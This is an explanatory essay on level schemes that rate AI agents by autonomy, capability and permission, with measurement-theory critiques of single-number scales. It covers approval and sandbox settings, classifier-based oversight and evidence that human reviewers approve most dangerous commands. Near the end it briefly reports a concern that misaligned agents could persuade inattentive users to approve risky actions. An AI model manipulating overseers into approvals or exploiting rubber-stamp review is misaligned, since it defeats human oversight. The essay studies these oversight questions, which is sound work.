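# Do early autonomy and capability levels for AI agents help or distort oversight?

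## Level schemes for AI agents and what oversight asks of them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, while a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent may run code, edit files, send messages or place orders. Since 2023, researchers, companies and AI developers have published level schemes that sort agents into numbered or ranked categories, often five or six, by how independently they act or how much they can do. Some organisations already choose safeguards by level. People who study automation have long argued over whether such scales help or mislead the people who oversee machines, and people now debate the same question about agents.

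Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for two decisions an overseer has to make. The sandbox, a barrier that the operating system enforces, limits what Codex's commands can touch. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, the "Auto" preset lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands in the user's working folder without asking, but Codex must ask before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. A user can change either setting independently, so if Codex is set never to ask, it may be able only to read files or it may have access to the whole machine.

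A security reviewer deciding how a company's engineers may run Codex has to settle which folders it may change, which network addresses it may reach and who reviews its requests for permission. OpenAI has published some of its own rules for in-house use. Codex may write only inside approved folders and may reach expected network destinations, but unfamiliar ones need approval. A level would instead reduce these separate rules to one figure that the reviewer could enter on a form and compare with the figure for another agent.

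Giving an agent a single autonomy level loses information. In the Auto preset, Codex acts alone inside the working folder and under supervision outside it, so it sits at two points on any scale of independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that organisations choose autonomy separately for each class of task. At the low end, a human makes every decision. Further up, a human must approve certain actions, and at the top, a human monitors a fleet of agents and has a kill switch.

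### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without its user's or overseer's involvement. Capability is what an agent or model can do, regardless of what it is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two with simple cases. An agent that does well on tests of ability still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it works through sums in the background all day with nobody watching. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes, from a manual one that asks before most edits and commands to one that skips nearly all prompts. A user can switch among most of them with a keystroke, without changing the underlying model.

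Employees often need a signature before doing a task they are able to do alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction between ability and permission to the agents their employer, ExxonMobil, uses. They rate what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do on separate scales. The second scale measures authorised autonomy, the independence that an organisation permits an agent, which may differ from the independence the agent shows in use.

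Approval is also a limited safeguard because it doesn't make an action, such as deleting a database, any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps a separate scale for an agent's reach, meaning what its tools can affect, and counts reversibility as part of reach. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll back.

Researchers disagree even about what counts as an "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. One from 2023 requires actions that consistently serve a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy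 in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and uses a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it act. Two overseers counting the agents in one company could therefore reach very different totals before either had assigned a level.

### Four jobs for a level

Overseers use levels for four jobs: to give people a common word, to sort cases for review, to trigger obligations and to inform users.

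Giving people a common word is the most modest of these purposes. Lawyers, risk officers and engineers have to discuss the same agent, and "Level 2" is quicker to say than a page of settings. A scheme for this purpose should be short and easy to remember. Slightly imprecise boundaries between levels do little harm, but a label with two meanings does more. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *INSYTE* that a Level 3 car needs a human ready to take over, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar conflict among AI schemes. One scale reserves the label "AI as an agent" for full autonomy, although most software that people call AI agents is not fully autonomous.

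Sorting agents for review is more demanding. Reviewers have limited time, and a level can help them decide which agents to examine closely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues to help place a company's in-house agents in risk tiers, with stricter controls at higher levels. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues have reviewers rate capability first, because it limits how much autonomy is feasible. The reviewers then weigh possible harm, reversibility and accountability, and lower the permitted level until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is still too high with a human in full control, the system goes back for redesign.

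A level can trigger obligations, so that someone must run a test, file a report or add a safeguard once an agent or model reaches it. AI developers use capability thresholds this way, stating in advance the level of ability at which they will add safeguards. Feng and colleagues propose something similar for autonomy, with an outside body certifying the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or moved to a new environment.

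The same paper shows how a pass-or-fail threshold can mislead. One agent can earn money unaided and passes the test, while another fails only because it needs its user to approve a step. If the user can give that approval with one click, the two agents carry much the same risk.

Users want to know what the machine will do and what it leaves to them. They can learn little about that from a level number unless it comes with instructions, and a brand name can draw their attention away from it. Porter and colleagues cite research finding that the name "Autopilot" raised people's sense of the system's safety without justification. Tesla gave that name to a Level 2 driving system, which the human must keep supervising.

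A scheme can do one of these jobs well and another badly because the jobs have different requirements. A glossary entry can be vague, but a trigger must be precise enough that a company with money at stake cannot argue its way around it. Sorting requires that the level rise with the danger, and autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. For its study, Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether systems were running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. A reviewer who started with the most autonomous agents would inspect the system monitor before the agent retrieving medical records. These groups come from the extremes of the data, the scores are a model's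 estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated, but the results are enough to show that ranking by autonomy can differ from ranking by risk.

A low autonomy level also doesn't guarantee that the human reviewing an agent's actions will catch many of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, a second model that checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary use.

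Claude Code used to ask its user about each action by default, and now the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. This change is awkward for level schemes because it moves Claude Code up a scale based on what the user does, but hardly moves it on one based on whether anything checks an action before it happens.

### Where the levels came from

Scales of automation date back to factories in the 1950s, but the most influential one came from undersea work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. They set out ten levels as a range of options for designers, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Intelligent, fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist, and Sheridan and Verplank did not expect them soon. They favoured adding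 modest computer help while people kept the planning and the decisions.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later divided the work into four functions, each of which could have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a machine might gather data with almost no help, while its operator makes the choice alone. They still aimed to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far.

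The engineering society SAE went back to a single scale for its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5 and have since entered some American state laws. Several agent schemes descend from that scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly adapt it. Within about four decades, a set of options for people designing a machine had become a label that other people put on a finished one. The categories have to meet a much higher standard in the second use, because a company cannot ignore a regulator's label the way a designer can ignore Level 6.

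### The dispute over early levels

Four ideas from the study of measurement help in judging any such label. *Reliability* is the degree to which different assessors, or one assessor at different times, assign the same category. It is poor if two reviewers read the same Codex settings and one writes "Level 2" and the other "Level 4". *Validity* is the degree to which a category captures what people say it captures and supports the decisions they base on it. Every reviewer might agree that a nightly clean-up agent is Level 5, but the level would still be an invalid guide to danger if the agent can delete only temporary files. *Reification* means treating a category made for convenience as if it were a thing found in the world, as when a manager asks what year agents will "reach Level 4", though Level 4 is only a line that some authors drew. The fourth idea is the difference between *nominal*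 categories, which have no order, like "coding agent" and "shopping agent", and *ordinal* categories, which do, like "asks before every action", "asks before some" and "never asks".

Zheng and colleagues argue that different reviewers and teams must reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, because deployment approvals and accountability may depend on those conclusions. Such consistency makes a scheme reliable but not necessarily valid. If a scheme has clear instructions but measures the wrong dimension, reviewers will confidently agree on an unhelpful number.

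People who want levels now point first to the problems of having none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that rules without gradations would hold very different agents to identical standards, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others. Reviewers also have to decide now whether to approve agents such as Codex, and without a published scheme they will use private ones that outsiders cannot criticise. Supporters of early levels therefore treat a rough scale as a first draft and expect use to show where it fails. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the older automation levels in that spirit, arguing that simplifying or elaborating the model would meet some of the objections to its use in design. Even Porter and colleagues, who list six faults in single-number scales, credit them with helping people in different fields to compare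 systems and plan ahead.

The opposing worry is that early categories become fixed before anyone knows whether they are right. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that readers had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". It also quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which found the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman himself objects that putting the levels on a single line taught designers that more automation must mean less human control. He includes one of his own textbooks among the works that repeated this idea, and he argues that good design can provide a great deal of both automation and control. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces, go further. They call levels-of-automation frameworks "abstractions suffering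 a crisis of confidence" and doubt that the frameworks are useful at all for designing highly automated systems.

Much of this criticism concerns levels as a tool for designing machines, so it does not settle whether a reviewer with forty agents to assess is better off with a rough scale. The worry that levels will harden applies whether or not they are useful for design. Once forms, contracts and training courses refer to Level 3, people have to revisit all of them if its meaning changes, and those who might have noticed a mistake in the scale have learned to see agents through its categories. Defenders of early levels also expect mistakes, but they disagree with the critics about how easily those mistakes can be corrected later. That depends heavily on what the levels are used for. Rewording a glossary takes an afternoon, while moving a threshold that determines legal duties can cause disputes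 among companies, regulators and insurers. Someone could consistently support levels as vocabulary now and oppose letting them trigger any requirements yet.

Older classifications give some evidence about that downside. The levels for driving automation are a useful comparison because engineers published them while the technology was immature and lawmakers then built on them. However, a car performs one kind of task, while an agent's tasks can change with every new tool. Psychiatry is useful because its diagnostic manual, the DSM, has been revised repeatedly while treatment and insurance depended on it. But psychiatrists classify conditions that nobody designed, whereas a developer can alter an agent's autonomy by changing a setting.

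## How the published schemes define their levels

The published schemes differ in what they classify, which may be a model, an agent as its developer designed it, an agent as one company uses it, or a single task. They also differ in the tests they use to decide the level and in what people are meant to do with the result.

### From performance to control

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the earliest of these schemes, which ranks AI systems by performance on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, a Level 1 system does about as well as an unskilled human. Level 2 requires matching the median skilled adult, Level 3 the 90th percentile and Level 4 the 99th, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. The scheme also labels each system "narrow" or "general" according to its range of tasks. AlphaGo,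 DeepMind's Go-playing program, counted as a Level 4 narrow system, while the general chatbots of 2024 reached only Level 1.

An overseer can learn little about supervision from a system's performance level. AlphaGo would hold the same rank whether it played its own moves or a human approved each one first. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, ranked systems by how much control people cede to them. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) draws on a similar table from the AI company Hugging Face, and describes its levels as depending on the range of functions a system has and on who decides when and how to use them. The table doesn't cover what the system can reach in the outside world or the user's role at each level.

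Feng and colleagues base their whole scale on the user's role. They object that earlier frameworks, including those of Morris and Mitchell, imply that powerful models belong at the high levels. To show otherwise, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and request stay the same while the division of labour between user and agent changes. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

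At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search queries and summarises pages on demand. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides up a plan with the agent and can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. At Level 3 the agent plans and does most of the work, and the user is a consultant who offers expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan only for information and comes back to the user when it is stuck or needs permission. At Level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

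Each level requires the developer to provide certain controls, which an assessor can check for. If the user cannot take over, the agent is not at Level 2. Some levels are harder to tell apart. Before writing its report, the Level 4 agent in the example picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. An assessor would have to distinguish the two levels partly by how the agent words its questions.

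An overseer could also wrongly assume that the user is human. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. The specialist could therefore be rated Level 1 because the chatbot, as operator, directs its every step, even if no human is watching the system.

### One scale or several

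Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each running from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale describes how much a system depends on its principal, the person or people who direct it. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone and relies on the principal's input for "critical determinations". At A.4 it needs no oversight in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it never needs any.

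Efficacy is how far an agent can change its surroundings. The assessor rates the agent's impact as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, then rates the environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the ratings in a matrix, which is equivalent to scoring impact as 1, 2 or 3 and adding 0, 1 or 2 for the environment. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. An agent with complete control of a simulation scores E.3, the same as one with a slight effect on physical objects. They offer the matrix only as initial guidance, and say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses and that including speed, scale or reversibility might improve it.

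Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality ranges from mastering a single task to covering everything people do with their minds. The four scores together form an "agentic profile". AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model with access to tools, both score A.3 for autonomy. AlphaGo scores 1 for both efficacy and generality because it only plays Go, while Claude scores 3 for both. A reviewer who saw only the autonomy score could not distinguish a program that plays a board game from a model that can operate a computer.

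The scales also inform different decisions. Higher autonomy calls for closer monitoring, so an A.1 agent might need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent might need continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Efficacy affects how strong the safety measures should be, and generality affects whether rules for a single sector are enough. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that an agent is doing what people want. A long plan with several competing aims is harder to check than a summary, which is easy to compare with one a human wrote.

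The extra detail makes rules harder to write. Four scales with six grades each allow 1,296 profiles, and no regulator will write a separate rule for each one. Someone would have to decide which combinations matter, and that decision could bring back much of the simplification the four scales avoid.

Soder and colleagues consider similar properties but combine them into one level from 1 to 5. They ask how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how open its access to tools and outside systems is. These properties can suggest different levels for the same agent. For example, an agent might only reorder printer paper, but do so on its own schedule and with a company card. Its narrow job suggests Level 1 or 2, but its freedom from supervision suggests Level 5, so an assessor has to decide which property matters more.

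### Permission and the task

The ExxonMobil scheme, by Zheng and colleagues, has separate five-step scales for capability and permission. The capability scale runs from C1, a model or tool that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Zheng and colleagues compare a C3 agent to a junior operator, a C4 agent to a senior operator and a C5 agent to a plant manager. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5, and each level has a nickname describing the human's role. At A1 ("hands on"), a human calls the agent for one bounded task. At A2 ("instructions on"), the agent only gives advice, and people carry out every action. At A3 ("eyes on"), the agent acts under supervision. At A4 ("mind on"), people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 ("mind off"), people set only policies.

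In ExxonMobil's scheme, an agent's capability rating caps its permission level, so a C3 agent can have a permission level of at most A3. Feng and colleagues set no such cap, so they can rate their calculator agent high for autonomy. Under ExxonMobil's scheme, the same agent would probably rate near the bottom for capability, so it could not receive a high permission level even if its calculations were harmless.

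Zheng and colleagues apply both scales to an agent that maintains drilling-sensor data. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a supervising agent calls one sub-agent to detect the gaps, another to search job logs for the cause and a third to start a repair. Each sub-agent rates C3 by itself, but the whole system rates C4 because together they turn a goal into a chain of steps. A reviewer who checked the parts separately would have rated the system too low.

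ExxonMobil runs this agent at A3, one level below the maximum its capability allows, and a human approves consequential repairs. Without oversight, a job that fills in missing records could corrupt data that depends on those records. Zheng and colleagues say A2 would also work, with the agent recommending repairs and people making them. The company could switch between the two levels without reassessing the agent's capability.

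They justify A3 partly on the grounds that the repairs are reversible. But they also warn of a silent loss of data quality, which people can reverse only if they notice it before other systems use the bad data. Reversibility therefore depends on monitoring as well as on the action, and a reviewer who ticks "reversible" without considering monitoring could set the permission too high.

A second ExxonMobil system helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but is only allowed to advise. Engineers can't undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well, and they often need tacit knowledge to judge whether the system's answer is right. The company chose both cases from its own work, so they illustrate the method but don't show that other reviewers would assign the same levels.

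*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also separates capability from authority. It describes a highly capable system that has little delegated authority because a clinician must approve its actions. A system's level depends largely on its authority to execute actions. The framework treats clinical risk as partly separate, since an invasive procedure or a vulnerable patient can raise the stakes at any level.

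In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a clinical workflow, rather than to a whole product. Their five levels are informational support (A0), advice (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). The same hospital software could therefore be at A0 when it displays a guideline, A1 when it recommends a drug, A2 when it prepares the prescription for a doctor to confirm, and A3 when it sends routine reminders within set limits.

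This would suit an agent like Codex, which needs permission for some actions and not for others. An assessor could record both levels instead of averaging them. The list would be longer, though, and someone would have to update it whenever the workflow changes. Liu and Liu want independent evaluators to measure that burden and whether different people assign the same levels, neither of which their own examples establish.

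*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also divides clinical work into small tasks, such as summarising notes or reviewing medication. It assigns each task to one of four tiers based on risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. Tier 0 holds high-stakes work that physicians must lead, while Tier 1 covers low-risk drafting and summarising, so readers who assume that higher numbers mean more danger would misread Tier 0.

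### What people would do with the levels

Feng and colleagues propose recording an agent's certified maximum level in a digital document, an *autonomy certificate*, stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents could read it. The developer would set out the evidence for that level in an *autonomy case*, an idea taken from safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. Possible issuers of the certificate include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit evaluators such as METR, and private companies.

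The certificates would help people combine agents from different developers. If every agent in a team were at Level 1, they would all wait for someone to assign them work. A team of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. A developer could also use a certificate in a safety case, for example to support a claim that an agent will consult its user before acting. The strength of that claim depends on the user's answers, which the certificate does not cover.

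Soder and colleagues want levels to help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Their model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company behind the system. By analogy, users would bear most of the liability for low-level agents, and developers would bear more of it for high-level ones.

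The brief is inconsistent about where that shift begins. In its summary, responsibility moves towards developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text, liability moves away from users only at Levels 4 and 5. Someone harmed by a Level 3 agent could therefore have to sue a different party depending on which version applied. The scheme began in *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, which called its taxonomy preliminary. That description is reasonable, but a court could not apply the rule until someone had settled the boundary.

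Soder and colleagues point out other gaps in the analogy. British regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but nobody authorises agents. And if users escape liability whenever they have little control, they may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so Soder and colleagues would leave both users and developers with some responsibility at every level. They hope liability will encourage developers to build Level 3 or 4 agents with real control points, such as approval of payments. But a developer might add an approval button mainly to shift blame to the user. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, so such a button could shift liability without preventing much harm.

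Utah may put categories of this sort into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November 2026. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides. Assistive systems take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". Directive systems follow an officially approved written protocol, and a provider reviews their actions only afterwards. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". The office calls the draft "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

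### An agent that waits for sign-off

The last column of the table gives the level under each scheme that best fits a hospital agent that prepares a drug order and sends it to the pharmacy once a doctor has signed it. This arrangement is common for agents in other fields too.

| Scheme | What it classifies | What decides the level | Intended use | Agent awaiting sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | An AI system | Performance against skilled adults, and range of tasks | Discussing progress towards AGI | No placement; sign-off does not affect performance |
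| Mitchell and colleagues | An AI system | Control that people cede to it | Arguing against full autonomy | Depends on what else the system decides |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | An agent in its environment | Four separate scales | Matching oversight to an agent's properties | About A.3 for autonomy |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent as designed | The user's role | Design choices and certificates | Usually Level 4 |
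| Soder and colleagues | An agent | Breadth, control and access combined | Liability | Level 3 or 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A deployed system | Capability, then acceptable risk | Company approval | A3 |
| Liu and Liu | One task and action | Authority to execute, and human authorisation of each case | Clinical governance | A2 |
| Utah's draft | A clinical AI system | What happens before a clinician decides | State law | Assistive, if the review is meaningful |

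Feng and colleagues list signing off on consequential actions among the approver's jobs, which supports a Level 4 rating. But their Level 1 agents also need approval before they act, and their Level 3 agents combine simple approvals with fuller consultation. The level depends on who did the planning, even though the doctor may see the same screen and press the same button either way. An agent told to write up an order for a drug and dose the doctor chose is closer to Level 1, while an agent that read the patient's chart and chose the drug itself is at Level 4.

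Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied automation in the 1990s. On a five-level scale adapted from theirs, the hospital agent is at level 3, where the machine acts once a human consents. At level 4, it would act unless the human vetoed it. Feng's user roles do not directly distinguish consent from veto.

The hospital agent fits ExxonMobil's A3 because it carries out the action itself. If it only drafted the order and the doctor had to enter it in the pharmacy system, it would be at A2. However, A3 also includes agents that act without approval, if people can reverse the action or limit the damage some other way. Someone who knows only that an agent is at A3 therefore cannot tell whether a human approves any of its actions.

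Liu and Liu's clinical gradient uses sign-off to separate A2 from A3. An order is at A2 as long as the doctor gives explicit and informed authorisation for that patient's case. An agent that can send orders without authorisation for each one is at least A3. ExxonMobil's A3 covers both sides of this boundary, so adding or subtracting a level does not convert one scheme into the other. The labels are likely to cause confusion, because "A2" means advice only at ExxonMobil and execution with confirmation in the clinical gradient. If a hospital using the clinical gradient bought an "A2" agent from a vendor using ExxonMobil's definitions, it would expect the agent to place orders, but the agent would only make suggestions.

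In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, the doctor's signature is a critical determination, which suggests autonomy level A.3. The signature may also lower the agent's efficacy score, because they call an environment mediated when a human decision comes between the agent's output and its effects. Removing the signature could then raise both scores, even though they are meant to describe separate properties.

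In the clinical schemes, a system's category depends partly on what the doctor actually does when signing off. Utah's draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. If a doctor signs a batch of forty orders without reading them, the same software could move from the assistive class to the integrated autonomous one. Liu and Liu require authorisation to be informed, so the unread batch would also raise doubt about whether the software belongs at A2. Under Feng's scale the agent would stay at Level 4, because the level depends on how the developer designed it. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about misaligned agents that gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions, but they treat these as open problems in designing Level 4 agents.

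People already translate between schemes despite these differences. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, equates Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate" autonomy, A.3, with Feng's Level 2. But Level 2, where the user can take over at any point, is closer to A.2, where the principal must be ready to take control at any time. An A.3 system does most of the work itself and asks for input on critical matters, as Feng's Level 3 and 4 agents do. If a rule covered agents with "intermediate" autonomy or higher, a company using the Index's translation would include its Level 2 agents, while one comparing the definitions directly might leave them out.

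## Whether one number can describe an agent: arguments from measurement theory

Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent X does 10,000 small calculations a day without supervision. It gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs a cent, so its 100 daily mistakes cost $1 in total. Agent Y makes 100 payments a day under supervision. It still gets 1% of them wrong, and that one daily mistake costs $500. X would get the higher level on a scale of autonomy, although Y loses the company 500 times as much money.

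The expected loss is the number of actions times the share that go wrong times the cost of each mistake. Supervision mainly reduces the share that go wrong, because a supervisor catches some errors in time. An autonomy level therefore gives some information about that share but none about the cost of a mistake. If X's mistakes cost $5 each instead of a cent, X would lose as much as Y, but its level would not change.

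The level is still informative about one agent whose work stays the same. If Y's supervisor catches four errors out of five, raising Y's level by removing the supervisor would increase the error rate from 1% to 5% and the expected loss from $500 to $2,500 a day. The level becomes misleading when people use it to compare Y with X, as a reviewer sorting forty different agents would have to.

### Several properties in one number

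Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two everyday meanings of "autonomy" in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and the other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed. A failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than it can handle.

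An overseer most needs to find agents that are trusted too much, which requires comparing each agent's capability with its permissions. A single number that averaged the two could give the same middling score to a capable rover under tight control and an incompetent agent under no control. ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission avoid this problem.

A machine can also be at several levels at once. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gave this as one reason for the US Defense Department to abandon autonomy levels. The board, a group of outside advisers, had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels. A drone might fly itself between waypoints while one person points its camera and another decides where it should go next. This division of work can change for take-off and landing. A single level for the whole drone would leave out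 most of this information.

The board also complained that the military services had turned levels into development roadmaps, with milestones based on what the computer could do. In the board's view, this led engineers to concentrate on the machine and neglect the tools people needed to work with it, so the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The board wanted designers to look instead at who makes each decision, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and at how that changes during a mission. It also wanted them to state their trade-offs, such as accepting a system that copes badly with surprises because it does better in expected conditions.

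This advice was for people who design and buy drones. The board wanted the military to use more automation, and it objected to levels partly because they added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. The board relied on its members' judgement and didn't compare projects that used levels with projects that didn't. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in response to the board's report, so their agreement is not independent support. But the Auto preset in Codex supports the point about simultaneous levels.

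A single number loses more information when the properties it combines often rank agents differently. On the four scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, one agent clearly outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Only about 23% of the 839,160 possible pairs of different score profiles meet that condition. In the other 77% or so, each agent scores higher than the other on at least one scale, so a single number can rank them only by using weights that somebody chose.

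That calculation treats every profile as equally common, but among real agents some profiles are more common than others. If autonomy, reach and generality usually rise together, one number would lose much less information. Psychologists make a similar argument about intelligence. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the leading theory of human mental abilities, which has a general factor at the top because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Most psychologists accept the general factor as a summary of that pattern but disagree about whether it is a real thing.

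Someone could justify a single level for agents in the same way, by rating a few hundred deployed agents on each property separately and checking whether the ratings rise and fall together. But a correlation found in one year's agents could disappear in the next year's, because a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities, as Feng and colleagues point out. People can't separate their abilities like this, for example by switching off their memory while keeping their reasoning.

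### Order and equal steps

An ordinal scale gives an order, but its steps need not be equal. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ten kilograms is twice five. The definitions of autonomy levels give an order at most, but people easily start treating the levels as equally spaced.

Suppose one department has an agent at Level 1 and another at Level 5, and a second department has two agents at Level 3. Both departments average 3. But the definitions fix only the order of the levels, so the company could rename Level 5, the top level, "Level 10" without changing what any level means. The first department would then average 5.5, while the second would still average 3. Comparing the averages therefore gives a result that depends on how the levels are numbered. A manager could safely report how many agents are at the second-highest level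 or above, because renumbering would not change that count.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix has a related problem. Complete control of a simulation and a slight effect on physical objects both score E.3 only because moving from a simulation to the physical world counts for two steps of impact. If it counted for three, the agent with the physical effect would score higher. A reader who sees only "E.3" cannot tell which weights produced it.

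Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. For example, one agent might choose its own goals but ask before each purchase, while another follows a fixed plan and never asks. SAE's standard now calls its driving levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", though it still numbers them from 0 to 5.

This objection is strong against scales that combine several properties, but much weaker against a scale that runs from "asks before every action" through "asks before some" to "never asks", where each step removes some of the approvals the previous step required. The levels of such a narrow scale have a real order, but they leave out most of what an overseer wants to know.

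### Construct validity

Reviewers can't observe an agent's overall autonomy directly, so they infer it from behavior, such as how often the agent stops to ask for permission. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described construct validation as a way to deal with it. A *construct* is an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and assume test performance reflects. An employer who only wants a puzzle to predict good work can compare puzzle scores with later work. Construct validation is for attributes that no such measure fully defines.

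Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) That is enough to use the test for predicting sweaty palms, but a psychologist needs more evidence to claim that it measures proneness to anxiety. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which helps rule out the explanation that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships a *nomological network*.

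Researchers could apply the same kind of test to an autonomy scale. If Level 4 agents are more independent than Level 2 agents, they should work longer between human interventions and leave more of their mistakes for people to discover afterwards. The level should not simply follow the size of the underlying model, because the scale would then be measuring capability rather than autonomy.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, not to the test itself. A level could therefore be a valid basis for deciding how often to inspect an agent's logs but not for setting an insurance premium. Messick wrote mainly about tests of people, but he used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including that of objects and institutions,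 so a level assigned to an agent also counts as a score.

Messick named two threats to every assessment. An assessment can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as when a level depends on the number of approval prompts but not on whether anyone reads them. It can also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant. For example, a reviewer might give an agent a lower level because its developer wrote reassuring documentation.

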